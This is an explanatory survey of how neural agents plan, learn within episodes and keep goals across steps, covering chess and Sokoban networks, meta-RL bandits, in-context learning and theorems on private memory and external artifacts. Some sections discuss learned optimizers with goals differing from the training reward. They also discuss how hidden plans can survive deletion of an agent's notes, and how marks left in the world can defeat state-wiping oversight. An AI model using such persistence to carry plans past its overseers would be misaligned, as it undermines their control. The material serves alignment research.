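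They then changed the plans by altering the network's activations. In levels designed with a short and a long route, they made the network represent the short route as one it would never take and the long route as the one it would take. The network then solved the level by the long route 98.8% of the time when they altered the plan for the player in the last layer, and 80.6% of the time when they altered the plan for a box. Random changes of similar size succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time, respectively, so the network does use these plans to choose its moves.

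Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism, which resembles the marking of squares in the maze. The network starts paths at the boxes and targets and extends them one square at a time until they meet. A wall produces negative values that spread back along the path and erase it, so another route can replace it. If two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one remains.

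The same team tested how much the network relies on its stored plan. They repeatedly erased what the plan-carrying parts of the state had kept from earlier steps, but let the network recompute those parts from the board. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other parts in the same way reduced it by 10.5%. The comparison is somewhat uneven because there were 59 plan-carrying parts and 37 others, but erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

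The stored plan counts as memory of past inputs under the definition used here, because the network built it from earlier boards. But everything in the plan about the puzzle can be worked out from the current board, so erasing the plan loses only the work the network has already done.

Extra time also has limits. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tested a version of the network adapted to larger boards on simple, long zigzag corridors. It solved every board up to 15 by 15 but failed from 16 by 16 onwards, no matter how many extra steps it had. The 2025 study found that making the connections that extend paths 1.4 times stronger let the network keep longer paths stable and solve a 40 by 40 level. The 15 by 15 limit therefore probably arose because paths faded before they were complete, which extra time doesn't prevent.

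The 2024 study also trained a ResNet on the same game. This network keeps no state between moves, so it has to do all its planning within one pass.

| Training steps | Standard levels, no state | Standard levels, with state | Medium levels, no state | Medium levels, with state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 87.8% | 95.4% | 18.6% | 47.9% |
| 500 million | 93.1% | 97.9% | 39.7% | 66.6% |
| 2 billion | 97.9% | 99.3% | 59.4% | 76.6% |

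The medium set is the harder of the two, despite its name. The network with state does better throughout, and its advantage is greatest on the levels that require more planning, as Hubinger and colleagues' argument predicts. But the ResNet also lacks recurrence within a move and has more than twice as many parameters, so the gap can't be attributed to state alone. The ResNet also kept improving, and after 2 billion steps it solved more medium levels than the network with state had after 100 million.

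Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a ResNet trained on Sokoban, and Taufeeque and colleagues report that their Sokoban ResNet represents plans that influence its moves. Unlike Leela, these networks never received earlier positions in training, so they are better evidence that planning can emerge without memory of past inputs. However, the researchers studied them in less detail than the recurrent networks.

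### Planning ahead in language models

A language model chooses one token per pass, and its layers limit how much it can compute before each choice. It might still prepare for later words. Jenner and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Pal and colleagues partly decoded future tokens from a language model's activations at earlier positions. That study did not focus on whether this information influences the next token, the kind of influence that patching tests for in Leela. A model that has just written "the capital of France is" may represent "Paris" early because the answer is easy to predict, without having chosen any earlier word to lead up to it.

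Jenner and colleagues say that their chess results don't allow immediate conclusions about language models. Look-ahead may be unusually useful in chess, because a move that looks excellent can lose to a single reply. In much ordinary writing, a poor choice does less harm, and a model can often recover in the next sentence.

Language models can also plan over many passes by writing down intermediate results. Suppose someone asks for a seating plan for eight guests, two of whom aren't speaking to each other. The model can write a draft, then move one of the two if the draft seats them side by side. The model runs another pass for each new token, and the text it has already written holds the unfinished plan, as state does in Sokoban. This requires no record of earlier conversations.

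*Clarifying mesa-optimization* ranks such systems by how dangerous their planning could be. Powerful language models that reason step by step are at the lower end, and models that can also write plans to a scratchpad or database and use them later are in the middle. The paper argues that a single pass can't carry out searches of variable length, such as a tree search that continues until it finds an answer. On this view, dangerous planning depends much more on working space outside the network than on what a single pass can do.

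However, training may move some of that planning into the network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* compares models that reason in text to Leela. Developers let such a model try many chains of reasoning and then train it on the successful ones, much as Leela learned from the results of tree searches. If the comparison holds, a model could learn to reach in fewer passes the answers it once needed written reasoning to find. The paper uses the comparison to suggest that learned habits might override good reasoning in language models too, and it doesn't measure whether training moves planning into the network.

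### Does look-ahead imply a goal?

A network can contain a procedure for looking ahead without that procedure having an aim of its own, just as a route-finding app works out where each turn leads but the traveller chooses the destination. To find a goal, we would need to know how the network uses the futures it predicts, and whether it keeps favouring the same outcomes when circumstances change.

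The forgotten puzzles weaken the case that Leela's policy network has the goal of winning. Besides move probabilities, the network estimates each side's chance of winning from any position. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move it had chosen. A player who consistently aimed to win would use these estimates to choose the right move.

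A more charitable explanation is that the network didn't have these ratings when it chose its move, because it rates each resulting position in a separate pass. A simple program could try every legal move, have the network rate each resulting position and play the move with the best rating. Jenner and colleagues note that this produces stronger play than using the move probabilities alone. The program has to store its best rating so far, but it needs no earlier positions from the game. It is also a better candidate than the policy network for something that aims at winning, because it chooses each move by its predicted outcome.

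The preference for safe play leads to moves that the training objective would not reward. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* ran the original training search on the forgotten puzzles, and the search put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the right move. This conflict doesn't make the preference a rival goal, since a habit can also persist when it works against the objective. Nobody has shown that Leela's late layers favor quiet moves because of what those moves lead to.

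The Sokoban network is a stronger candidate. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues claimed that it settles whether agentic learned optimizers exist, because it has an internal planning process and a learned way of valuing plans. They also argue that its values differ from its training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the values the network assigns to paths don't reflect their length. It usually takes the shorter path anyway, because that path connects the box to the target sooner and then suppresses the alternatives. The researchers used this mechanism to make the network take the longer of two paths.

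Their claim that the network plans has good support, especially alongside the experiments in which Bush and colleagues changed its plans. The claim about different values is less convincing as evidence of a different goal. An agent that always follows the first plan it finds may sometimes take a slow route to the same goal. The Sokoban network still plans how to put boxes on targets, which is what training rewarded, and Taufeeque and colleagues call the difference benign.

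Bush and colleagues give some evidence that the network keeps pursuing its goal when circumstances change. In some examples it forms new plans after walls appear or disappear, and in others it plans for more boxes and targets than it was trained on. The board shows where the targets are at every step, and the network's tendency to build paths towards them comes from its fixed parameters. Erasing its stored state therefore destroys its current plan, but it can still form another for the same targets.

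## Agents that learn during an episode

When the task changes between episodes and an agent can discover the change only by acting, the agent needs memory of past inputs to perform well, because the present input doesn't show which task it is facing. For example, a gambler who forgets which slot machine has been paying can't recover that knowledge by looking at the machines. The Sokoban network, by contrast, can work out a new plan from the board if it loses its stored one.

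### A bandit with two arms

A bandit is a set of slot machines, called arms, with unknown payouts. Suppose a bandit has two arms that look the same. One pays a coin with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and a random draw before each episode decides which is which.

A memoryless player has the same input before every pull, so it pulls the left arm with some fixed probability p. Averaged over the two possible orders, it earns

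½ [0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)] + ½ [0.1p + 0.9(1 − p)] = 0.5

coins per pull. The result is the same for every p, so no amount of training can improve it.

Now suppose the player remembers its last pull and the result. It stays with an arm that has just paid and switches after a loss. If it has just pulled the good arm, it wins and stays with probability 0.9. If it has just pulled the bad arm, it loses and switches with probability 0.9. Either way, its next pull is on the good arm 90% of the time and earns on average

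0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A player that remembers every pull can count each result as a vote for one of the arms. A win on the left arm or a loss on the right arm is a vote for the left, and each vote is correct 90% of the time. If the left arm leads by d votes, the odds that it is the good arm are 9ᵈ to 1, so a lead of two votes gives odds of 81 to 1. The player pulls whichever arm is ahead.

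| Pull | No memory | Last pull only | All pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.878 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.893 |
| Total over ten pulls | 5.00 | 7.88 | 8.38 |

With more pulls, the last column approaches 0.9, what a player would earn if it knew the good arm from the start. The player needs to store only one number, the lead. Remembering a single pull provides 2.88 of the 3.38 coins that full memory adds over ten pulls.

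This bandit is easy because every pull is equally informative. If the arms' payouts are independent, the player learns nothing about the right arm by pulling the left one, and may have to give up a likely coin to find out whether the right arm is better.

### Training a network to learn

In 2016, two groups trained networks to do this kind of learning. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, called their method deep meta-reinforcement learning, and Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, described a very similar one. It works as follows:

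1. Pick a task at random, such as a new bandit, and set the network's internal state to its starting value.
2. Before each action, give the network the current observation, if there is one, along with its last action and the reward that followed. The network updates its internal state and chooses an action.
3. Use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to adjust the parameters so that the total reward increases.
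4. Repeat this with many tasks.
5. Fix the parameters and test the network on new tasks.

In Murphy's notation, with r for the reward and θ for the parameters, the state update is

zₜ₊₁ = SU_θ(zₜ, aₜ, rₜ, oₜ₊₁)

θ doesn't change at test time, so any improvement in the network during an episode must come from z. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the parameter updates as slow learning and the changes in internal state as fast adaptation. It adds that training rewards exploration only implicitly, because the objective is the total reward over a series of episodes, and an agent that learns about its task early can earn more in the rest of the series.

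Wang and colleagues reset the network's internal state at the start of each episode, which contained many pulls of the same bandit. Duan and colleagues instead kept the state across several episodes of one task and cleared it when the task changed. They scored the network on the whole series during training, so it could benefit from using one episode to prepare for the next.

Feeding the last action and reward back to the network also makes input harder to distinguish from memory. A network without any internal state could use them to stay after a win and switch after a loss, earning 0.82, because the surrounding software would have stored the last pull. To earn more, the network would need internal state or a longer record of past pulls.

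### The experiments of 2016

In the first experiment by Wang and colleagues, each arm of a two-armed bandit had its own payout probability, from 0 to 1. They trained a network with 48 recurrent units for 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls and then fixed its parameters. On new bandits, it lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard algorithms designed by people, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem. These results average the best five of 100 training configurations, so they overstate how well a typical network would do.

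The easiest of Wang and colleagues' other bandits had the same 0.9 and 0.1 arms as the example above. When they removed only the reward from the network's inputs, performance fell to chance on every bandit, including this one.

Another bandit had eleven arms and allowed five pulls per episode. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the arm that paid 5. The eleventh arm was the worst choice for the first pull alone, with an average payout of 0.55 compared with 1.4 for any other arm. But a player who starts with it can earn 5 on each of the next four pulls, for an average total of 20.55. Trying the other arms one by one and staying with the one that pays 5 once it is found gives an average total of 11. The network learned to pull the eleventh arm once and then the arm it had identified. This strategy depends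 on memory, since the player must remember the eleventh arm's payout to choose the next arm.

In another task, the network had to choose between two unfamiliar images, one of which earned a reward throughout the episode. Successful networks guessed on the first trial and chose correctly from the second trial onwards, even with images they had never seen in training. However, only 43% of training runs reached the best possible performance, even with the better of two architectures. Wang and colleagues also discuss a maze experiment in which the goal moved between episodes. A network with memory took about 100 steps to find the goal and about 30 to return to it. A network that saw only the current image didn't get any faster.

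Duan and colleagues first tested their network on bandits with between 5 and 50 arms. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, it earned 83.5 on average, compared with 82.8 for the Gittins index and 49.9 for random pulls. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9 and the Gittins index earned 463.7. When they trained the same network to copy the Gittins index's choices, it performed as well as the index, so it had enough capacity to do better, but reinforcement learning hadn't found the right parameters.

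They also tested the network in small random mazes, where it received only the view ahead as input. It took an average of 52.4 steps to reach the target in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, with the maze and target unchanged. Occasionally it forgot the target's location and had to search again. Training had included only two episodes per maze. When they allowed five during testing, the later episodes took about 43 steps each.

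### What the internal state contains

These networks may have learned less than the phrase "learning algorithm" suggests. In *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) proposed that the state carried between episodes is a belief about which task the agent is facing. They trained a second agent whose internal state they reset after every episode and whose input identified the task from the second episode on.

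In one test, one arm always paid and the other never did, and each of the ten pulls counted as an episode. Both agents averaged 9.5 coins, the highest possible average when the first pull is a guess. In the other test, the goal was at the left or right end of a corridor. Both agents searched for it in the first episode and went straight to it in the second.

Alver and Precup conclude that the original agent's state acts as a belief about the task. Their results show that such a belief is enough for good performance in these tests, but not that the original agent stored exactly this information. The belief also contains very little information, since there are only two possible tasks and one bit identifies the task. The tests show more clearly that the agent no longer needed memory from earlier episodes once the input identified the task.

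*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) makes a similar claim for recurrent agents trained on bandits and prediction tasks. Such an agent combines what it learned in training about the range of tasks with what it observes in the current one, so it can fail outside that range. Alver and Precup mention a simulated ant robot that had learned to walk forwards this way and couldn't adapt to walking in the opposite direction.

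### Learning within a context window

Language models can learn during use in a similar way, using the text in their context window instead of a recurrent state. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave a model a numerical reward after each response, then showed it all its earlier responses and rewards in the next round. They found that the responses improved as this record grew, and concluded that language models can perform reinforcement learning without any change to their parameters.

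But a growing record contains earlier attempts as well as rewards, and the attempts alone might produce the improvement. To separate the two effects, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, varied the rewards shown next to earlier attempts. They gave models programming problems and simple science tasks in a text-based environment, with either true rewards, flipped rewards that labelled the best attempts as the worst, random rewards, or no rewards.

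The improvement was nearly the same in every condition. On the programming problems, flipped rewards did slightly worse than true ones but still much better than no record of earlier attempts. Because the attempts could differ between conditions, Kwon and colleagues repeated the programming test with the same five attempts in each. Of 360 combinations of model and problem, 213 showed no improvement over working without a record. In another 133, the model improved, but true rewards did no better than random or flipped ones. Only the remaining 14 benefited from the true rewards. This count is somewhat strict, because a problem that the model solves equally well in every condition counts as insensitive to the rewards.

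A more direct test measured how often a model's program matched one of ten earlier attempts. This happened 16.3% of the time when the model hadn't seen the attempts and 34.3% of the time when it saw them without rewards. Adding rewards had an effect in the expected direction, raising the rate for the best attempt from 1.8% to 3.0% and lowering the rate for the worst from 3.1% to 2.5%. However, moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised its rate from 3.0% to 13.2%, a much larger effect than that of any change in rewards.

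Kwon and colleagues conclude that the models mostly imitate the examples in their context. They tested only small and mid-sized models, none specifically trained to learn from rewards. Programming also differs from a bandit task, because a failed program contains useful material even without its score, while a record of lever pulls is useless without the rewards. A model that ignores rewards when it can learn from examples might still use them when it has nothing else to learn from.

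Special training can make a large difference. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained language models much as Duan and colleagues had trained recurrent networks. A model played three episodes of the same game while its context window held everything that had happened so far, and training rewarded the total number of successes. The training games included Minesweeper, Wordle and Blackjack. The researchers then tested the model on two games it had not played in training: mazes and Mastermind, in which the player guesses a hidden sequence.

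| Third-episode success, 8-billion-parameter model | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 22% | 27% |
| Trained on single episodes | 45% | 21% |
| Trained on three-episode series | 55% | 59% |

A 14-billion-parameter version matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on average across the two games. To compare model sizes, Lin and colleagues took each model from the point in training where it did best in the third episode, which makes the trained models look somewhat better.

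These results show that training can produce models that learn in unfamiliar games, but they don't show that the models learn from reward. In Mastermind, the feedback on each guess helps to identify the sequence whether or not the model responds to reward, and a maze reveals its walls as the model moves through it. A test like Kwon and colleagues', with altered success signals and unchanged feedback, could show whether the models also learn from reward.

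Other researchers design the model to use rewards. In *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict both good actions and the future reward they should bring, based on experience in its context. They report especially large gains when that experience comes from poor play, where imitation alone would copy the mistakes.

### Whether the inner learner is an agent

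Hubinger and colleagues described the 2016 experiments as the closest that machine learning research had come to producing learned optimizers. In a later Alignment Forum debate about mesa-search and mesa-control, researchers disagreed about how close those experiments had come.

The terms come from *Selection vs Control*, which distinguishes searching through candidates (selection), as a route-finding app does, from steering as events unfold (control), as a thermostat does. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer covers only selection. A network that repeats its choice after a win and switches after a loss is a controller, because it never compares possible courses of action.

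The researcher who opened the debate at first saw the emergence of inner learning as significant evidence that learned optimizers are common. A reinforcement learning procedure seemed more worrying than a collection of thermostat-like rules because it could adapt to new situations and behave in clever, unexpected ways. The researcher later came to consider this only weak evidence, but still thought that trained systems would often acquire the wrong goals.

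A critic found the experiments unsurprising and regarded them as almost no evidence that networks contain search. The best policy for an unknown bandit is to explore and then use the best arm, so a well-trained network does that. The critic saw this as no different from a network using the ball's position to play Pong, and thought the behaviour looks special only because researchers have long studied bandits and call the solutions "learning algorithms".

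The two-armed bandit example supports the critic on this point. Staying after a win and switching after a loss raises earnings from 0.5 to 0.82, but this rule isn't goal-directed. Suppose the game changes so that a win empties the arm that paid, and the next coin can come only from the other arm. A player following the rule would still stay after a win, while a player who knew about the change and chose arms for their expected payout would switch.

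More complicated tasks might require a more agent-like system. The researcher who opened the discussion gave weather prediction as an example. If rain always lasts two days, a system can learn that fixed pattern. If the patterns keep changing, it has to work out from recent days which one applies. As the patterns become more varied, a good model of the weather starts to resemble a general learning procedure, with no clear point at which it becomes one. Even then, the system may only be predicting well, without trying to bring about any particular weather.

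The language model GPT-3 keeps no recurrent state, but it can do better at a task after seeing a few examples. Some participants thought it was mostly recognizing a task it already knew, such as arithmetic, rather than learning a new one. Others argued that the lack of recurrence makes little difference, because a network that sees the whole history can recompute anything a recurrent network would have stored. With a context window of one token, GPT-3 couldn't learn from earlier text.

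One participant proposed a counterexample in which a player announces a scrambled version of a secret random number and must reveal the number later. A recurrent network can store the secret, but a network that sees only the announcements would have to unscramble the number, which could be practically impossible. The participant then conceded that the problem disappears if the history also includes the random bits used to choose the number. Someone else pointed out that a recurrent network still differs from GPT-3 because it controls what goes into its memory, whereas GPT-3 doesn't control its history.

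### Why the training algorithm doesn't do the learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning already adjusts the network when an action is rewarded. One explanation in the debate for why the network would also learn a second procedure of its own was timing. The training algorithm can't use an action's result until the network has acted, so if acting well requires working something out from the latest observation, the network has to do this itself before the next update.

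A participant objected that this doesn't explain why a network would carry what it learns from one step to the next, since developers could update the parameters after every pull, in time for the next one. Another participant replied that in language modelling, a network has to work out what a writer is trying to do before it can predict the next word. The objector accepted this as learning in the everyday sense, but doubted that it required an inner reinforcement learning algorithm.

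The objector's preferred explanation was that parameter updates are a poor way to keep track of what has happened in an episode. In the two-armed bandit, a single win on the left arm should raise the player's confidence in that arm from 50% to 90%, but training normally changes parameters in much smaller steps. Larger steps would leave the player favoring the left arm at the start of the next episode, when the right arm is just as likely to be the good one. A number in the internal state, however, can change a lot after one pull and return to its starting value when the episode ends.

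A network's inner learning procedure can also specialize in the kind of task it was trained on. Wang and colleagues' networks did better on bandits with linked payouts if they had trained on such bandits, but this training made them worse on bandits with independent payouts. In tests with fixed parameters, the training algorithm is switched off, so all learning during the test has to happen in the network's internal state.

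### Using a reward and having a goal

An agent can learn how to obtain a reward without having a goal that differs from the training objective. In the bandit, the payout in the network's input is evidence about which arm is good. The network's tendency to choose arms that pay comes from its fixed parameters, and training rewarded that tendency.

Changing the reported payout can show whether the network relies on it. Suppose the machine reports wins as losses and losses as wins but pays out as before. The player that stays after a reported win ends up on the bad arm 90% of the time, and its earnings after the first pull fall from 0.82 to 0.18. If the reports are random, it earns 0.5. A player that still earns 0.82 in both cases must be getting its information from somewhere other than the reports.

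Wang and colleagues' networks needed the payout signal, since they performed at chance without it. Kwon and colleagues' models mostly did not depend on the reward signal, since flipping the rewards hardly changed their results. Neither finding establishes whether the system has a goal. A thermostat with a faulty sensor can overheat a house, which shows that it responds to the sensor but not that it values a high reading.

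If someone resets the bandit player's internal state halfway through an episode and also erases its record of the last pull, the player loses what it knew about the arms but keeps its way of responding to payouts. It has to guess on its next pull, but earns an average of 0.82 on the one after that.

The eleven-armed bandit could provide a more demanding test. The network's inputs are its last action, the reward that followed and the number of the current pull. Just before the fifth and last pull, researchers could reset the network's state and blank out the last action and reward, which would otherwise reveal the arm that gives a reward of 5. The network's only information would then be that it is on the fifth pull. The eleventh arm's clue would be useless because no pulls would be left in which to use it, and any other arm would give more reward on average. If the network chose one of those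 arms, this would suggest that it seeks information only when the information can increase its reward. If it still chose the eleventh arm, it might seek information for its own sake, or it might have a habit of pulling that arm whenever it has no record of earlier pulls.

A participant in the Alignment Forum debate suggested one way a different goal could arise. If training rewards are rare, an inner learner might develop its own measure of progress to get faster feedback. In a maze, for example, it might come to favour unexplored squares because exploring usually leads to the exit. It would have a goal of its own if it kept seeking out new squares after finding the exit, and found new ways to reach them when someone blocked its usual route. The experiments with bandits, mazes and language models didn't test for this.

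## How a goal persists from one moment to the next

A system that pursues a goal over many steps has to favour the same outcome at each step, so whatever determines that outcome has to persist throughout. The Sokoban network's goal was in its fixed parameters. A system's input can also supply the goal repeatedly, or the system or its software can store the goal in a record.

### A goal in fixed parameters

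Suppose a corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. An agent sees only the number of its own cell, and its policy is to move right from every cell until the wall beyond cell 5 stops it. From cell 2, it reaches cell 5 in three steps. If someone carries it from cell 4 back to cell 1, it reaches cell 5 four steps later. It doesn't need to know that it was moved, and it has no memory whose loss could disrupt its course. In this respect, the fixed parameters of a policy preserve a goal more reliably than memory does.

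Returning to the same place after a disturbance is only weak evidence of a goal, since a marble in a bowl does it too. If someone moved the agent's charger from cell 5 to cell 2, this agent would still go to cell 5. A more flexible agent also sees where the charger is and always moves towards it. This agent can follow the charger to any cell, but its policy is still a memoryless function that a table with 25 entries could store.

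Neither agent can complete a simple task that starts in cell 3 and requires visiting cell 1 and then cell 5. The agent should move left from cell 2 on the way to cell 1 and right on the way back, but its input is the same both times. An agent that always makes the same move in a given cell either never reaches cell 1 or never gets past cell 2 afterwards.

Acting at random helps, but it takes time. Suppose the agent always moves right from cell 1. From cells 2, 3 and 4 it moves right with a fixed probability and otherwise left. It fails if it reaches cell 5 before cell 1.

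| Probability of moving right | Success | Average steps from cell 1 to cell 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 16 |
| 1/4 | 90% | 112 |
| 1/10 | 98.8% | 1,840 |

A low probability of moving right makes early failure rare, but it also slows the agent's return trip. An agent that stores one bit, recording whether it has been to cell 1, always succeeds and returns in four steps.

The agent can do equally well without storing anything if its first visit to cell 1 leaves a visible change in the world. Suppose arriving there turns on a lamp that the agent can see from every cell. It then needs only the rule "left if the lamp is off, right if it is on". Some memoryless policy is optimal here because the present input shows everything that matters.

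If someone turns the lamp off while the agent is in cell 4, the agent goes back to cell 1 and starts again. It has lost its place in the errand, but the goal is still in its parameters. A system working on a long project therefore has to retain its goal, which fixed parameters can do, and keep track of its progress, which requires internal state or a visible mark unless the situation itself shows how much has been done.

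Fixed parameters can't hold a goal that the system receives only after training. If someone tells the agent at the start of each day which end of the corridor to visit, its parameters can contain a tendency to follow such instructions, but not that day's instruction. The agent must either receive that instruction in its input at every step or store it.

### Repeated calls with a growing history

A language-model agent usually gets its goal in this way. Suppose someone asks one to find a wedding venue that a wheelchair user can enter. On the first call, the network receives the request and returns a search command. On the second, it receives the request, its own command and the search results. On the twentieth, it receives everything so far, with the request still at the top. If g is the request and F is the function that the network computes from its fixed parameters, its action on call t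 is

aₜ = F(g, o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ)

F never changes, and the network carries nothing from call 19 to call 20. The goal persists because the software supplies it again on each call.

A goal can be lost in the software when a summary replaces a history that has grown too long. Waites imagines someone who mentions a gambling problem and then talks about sport for four hours. Repeated summaries keep the sport and drop the gambling problem, so when the user asks for betting tips, the chatbot no longer has the information that should make it refuse. Waites suggests pinning important documents, which means keeping them word for word whenever the history is summarized.

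An agent may not be able to tell that this has happened. Waites forced a summary after a single message and asked the agent whether its history had ever been summarized. The agent said no. It could describe the summary in its window, but explained it as a briefing from the start of the conversation. It answered correctly when Waites added a count of past summaries to its input. Similarly, if a summary slightly changed an agent's instructions, the agent would have no earlier version to compare them with.

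### Private notes and the full history

Suppose instead that the software keeps every input and action but deletes the agent's private notes, such as its written reasoning. Alexander proves in *Private memory confers no advantage* that deleting the notes would not, in general, prevent the agent from following a hidden plan from one step to the next.

At each step, Alexander's agent receives an observation, takes an action and may write a note hidden from its environment. Its choices can be random and can depend on all earlier observations, actions and notes. The theorem states that for every such agent π, there is an agent π′ that keeps no notes but has access to all earlier observations and actions. In every environment, each possible finite sequence of observations and actions is equally likely with π and π′. If the observations include rewards, the two agents therefore have the same expected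 total reward, provided that it exists.

When π writes its notes by a fixed rule, the proof is easy, because π′ can work out from the history what the notes would have been. When the notes are random, π′ can't know them, and Alexander defines its behaviour by a ratio:

π′(a | h) = P(h, a) / P(h)

Here h is the history so far, and P(h) is the probability that π would take the actions in h if it received the observations in h. P(h, a) is the same probability for h followed by action a. If π could never have produced h, π′ takes an arbitrary fixed action.

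The rest of the proof extends the history one event at a time. Given the same history, a new observation is equally likely for both agents, because it doesn't depend on the notes. A new action multiplies the history's probability by the ratio above under both π′ and π.

For example, let π toss a coin in private at the start, note "left" or "right" accordingly, and then move in the noted direction 90% of the time. Its first move is to the left with probability 0.5. Its first two moves are both to the left with probability

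½ × 0.9² + ½ × 0.1² = 0.41

So after one move to the left, π′ moves left again with probability 0.41/0.5 = 0.82, and after two such moves, with probability 0.89. π′ has no note of a preferred direction, but it uses its past moves as evidence of what the note would have been. Nobody could tell π′ from π by watching their moves.

The two agents behave differently if someone tampers with the record, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Suppose π's note reads "left", and we replace the history that both agents see with five moves to the right. π continues to move left 90% of the time because it follows its note. π′ now moves right about 90% of the time because it takes its direction from the past moves in the record, even if it didn't make them.

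Alexander points out that π′ can require far more computation than π. In general, it has to consider every sequence of notes that π might have written, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the history. With a one-bit note at each of 30 steps, there are more than a billion. With infinitely many possible notes, π′ has to add up infinite series. It needs much less computation if π reads only its latest note, because π′ can then go through the history once and update a probability for each possible note. But even a single note can require a lot of computation. In the Alignment Forum example of the player who announces a scrambled secret number, π can look the number up, while π′ has to unscramble it. Private memory may also make an agent easier to build.

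The theorem also doesn't apply to environments that can simulate the agent. An ordinary environment responds only to what the agent has done, but one that ran a copy of the agent and based rewards on the contents of its notes could treat π and π′ differently. A developer who reads an agent's notes is in a similar position. Alexander observes that a person's memory isn't really private either, since the brain is part of the world and other things can observe or alter it.

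Alexander's paper shows that a complete record of past inputs is enough for any lasting pattern of behaviour that private notes could support, if computing time doesn't matter. Despite its title, the paper doesn't show that memory is useless, because π′ has such a record. A developer who deletes an agent's reasoning after each step but keeps the rest of the history therefore can't assume that the agent will start afresh. Once the software begins to summarize the history, the theorem no longer applies, and a private note can preserve something that the summary omits.

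### Marks left in the world

The lamp in the corridor served the same purpose as a stored bit, although it wasn't part of the agent. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) describe such marks mathematically. They call an observation o an artifact of a different observation o′ if an agent that sees o must have seen o′ earlier. In their example, a reader who folds the corner of a page and later sees the fold knows that she has seen that page unfolded. In the corridor, the lit lamp is an artifact of cell 1.

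The definition of an artifact is broad. For example, an agent that starts in cell 3 can reach cell 5 only through cell 4, so seeing cell 5 means it has already been in cell 4. The sight of cell 5 is therefore an artifact of cell 4, although this is of little use to the agent.

Their reduction theorem states that if a history H contains an artifact, we can remove one earlier observation and lose no information about what the agent will see next. In symbols, with H′ for the shortened history and I for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another,

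I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′)

The proof splits the information in H into the part from H′ and whatever the removed observation adds. The artifact already determines the removed observation, so that observation adds nothing. With k artifacts of different observations, we can remove k observations. The proof assumes that the artifact determines which earlier step showed o′, but the definition doesn't require this. The lit lamp, for instance, shows that the agent has been to cell 1 but not when.

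To test the idea, Martin and colleagues placed agents in a 13-by-13 grid. Each cell has its own faint pattern of black and white pixels. An agent sees the patterns of its own cell and the eight around it, but not the walls or the goal. It earns 1 point whenever it reaches the goal, and then returns to the start. It chooses each action from its present observation alone.

Martin and colleagues use "memory" to mean capacity, the number of weights an agent has for learning how good each action is. They count memory as externalized if an agent with a visible path does at least as well as an agent with more weights and no path. In a May talk also titled *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin (2026) added that every agent of the same size or smaller must do worse without the path.

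The table shows the total reward of the simpler type of agent, averaged over 30 runs per setting. In one setting, the researchers drew the shortest path to the goal on the floor. In another, each agent left a trail that gradually faded.

| Weights per action | View in pixels | No path | Shortest path visible | Agent's own trail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 × 4 | 184 | 6,467 | 250 |
| 64 | 8 × 8 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 2,029 |
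| 256 | 16 × 16 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 20 × 20 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 24 × 24 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 8,085 |

An agent with 16 weights and the path earned over three times as much as one with 64 weights and no path. An agent with 256 weights and the path outperformed the largest agent without it.

These comparisons probably overstate how much memory the path replaces. As the table shows, agents with fewer weights also had smaller views. Only about one in ten pixels is black, so a 4-by-4 patch looks much the same in many cells. The path may therefore have helped the smallest agents mainly by showing them where they were. Martin and colleagues also tested small neural networks that always had the full view. The shortest path raised these networks' total reward by between 2% and 71%, compared with a 35-fold increase for the smallest simple agent.

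The shortest path is also more like a map than a record of what the agent has done. Even a path drawn by a random walk helped most of the simple agents, presumably as a landmark. Only the agent's own trail depends on its past, and it had a smaller effect. Agents with 256 weights and a trail did better than agents with 400 weights and no trail, which meets the researchers' test, but the smaller agents also did better when neither had a trail. Between agents of the same size, the trail added 11% at 256 weights, 19% at 400 and 4% at 576.

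Training rewarded the agents only for reaching the goal, not for leaving or using a trail, and the trail became useful as a side effect. This is a problem for a developer who hopes to prevent long-term plans by wiping a system's internal state, whenever the system can change something it will see again later. However, the agents used their trails to find a goal that training rewarded, and the experiment gives no sign that trails produce new goals.

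### Records that change what an agent pursues

Developers provide notes and long-term memory on purpose. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that they will become common, because an assistant that can't learn on the job is about as limited as an employee who can't form new memories. Herd also argues that such memory can change what an agent in effect pursues, even if its parameters and instructions stay the same.

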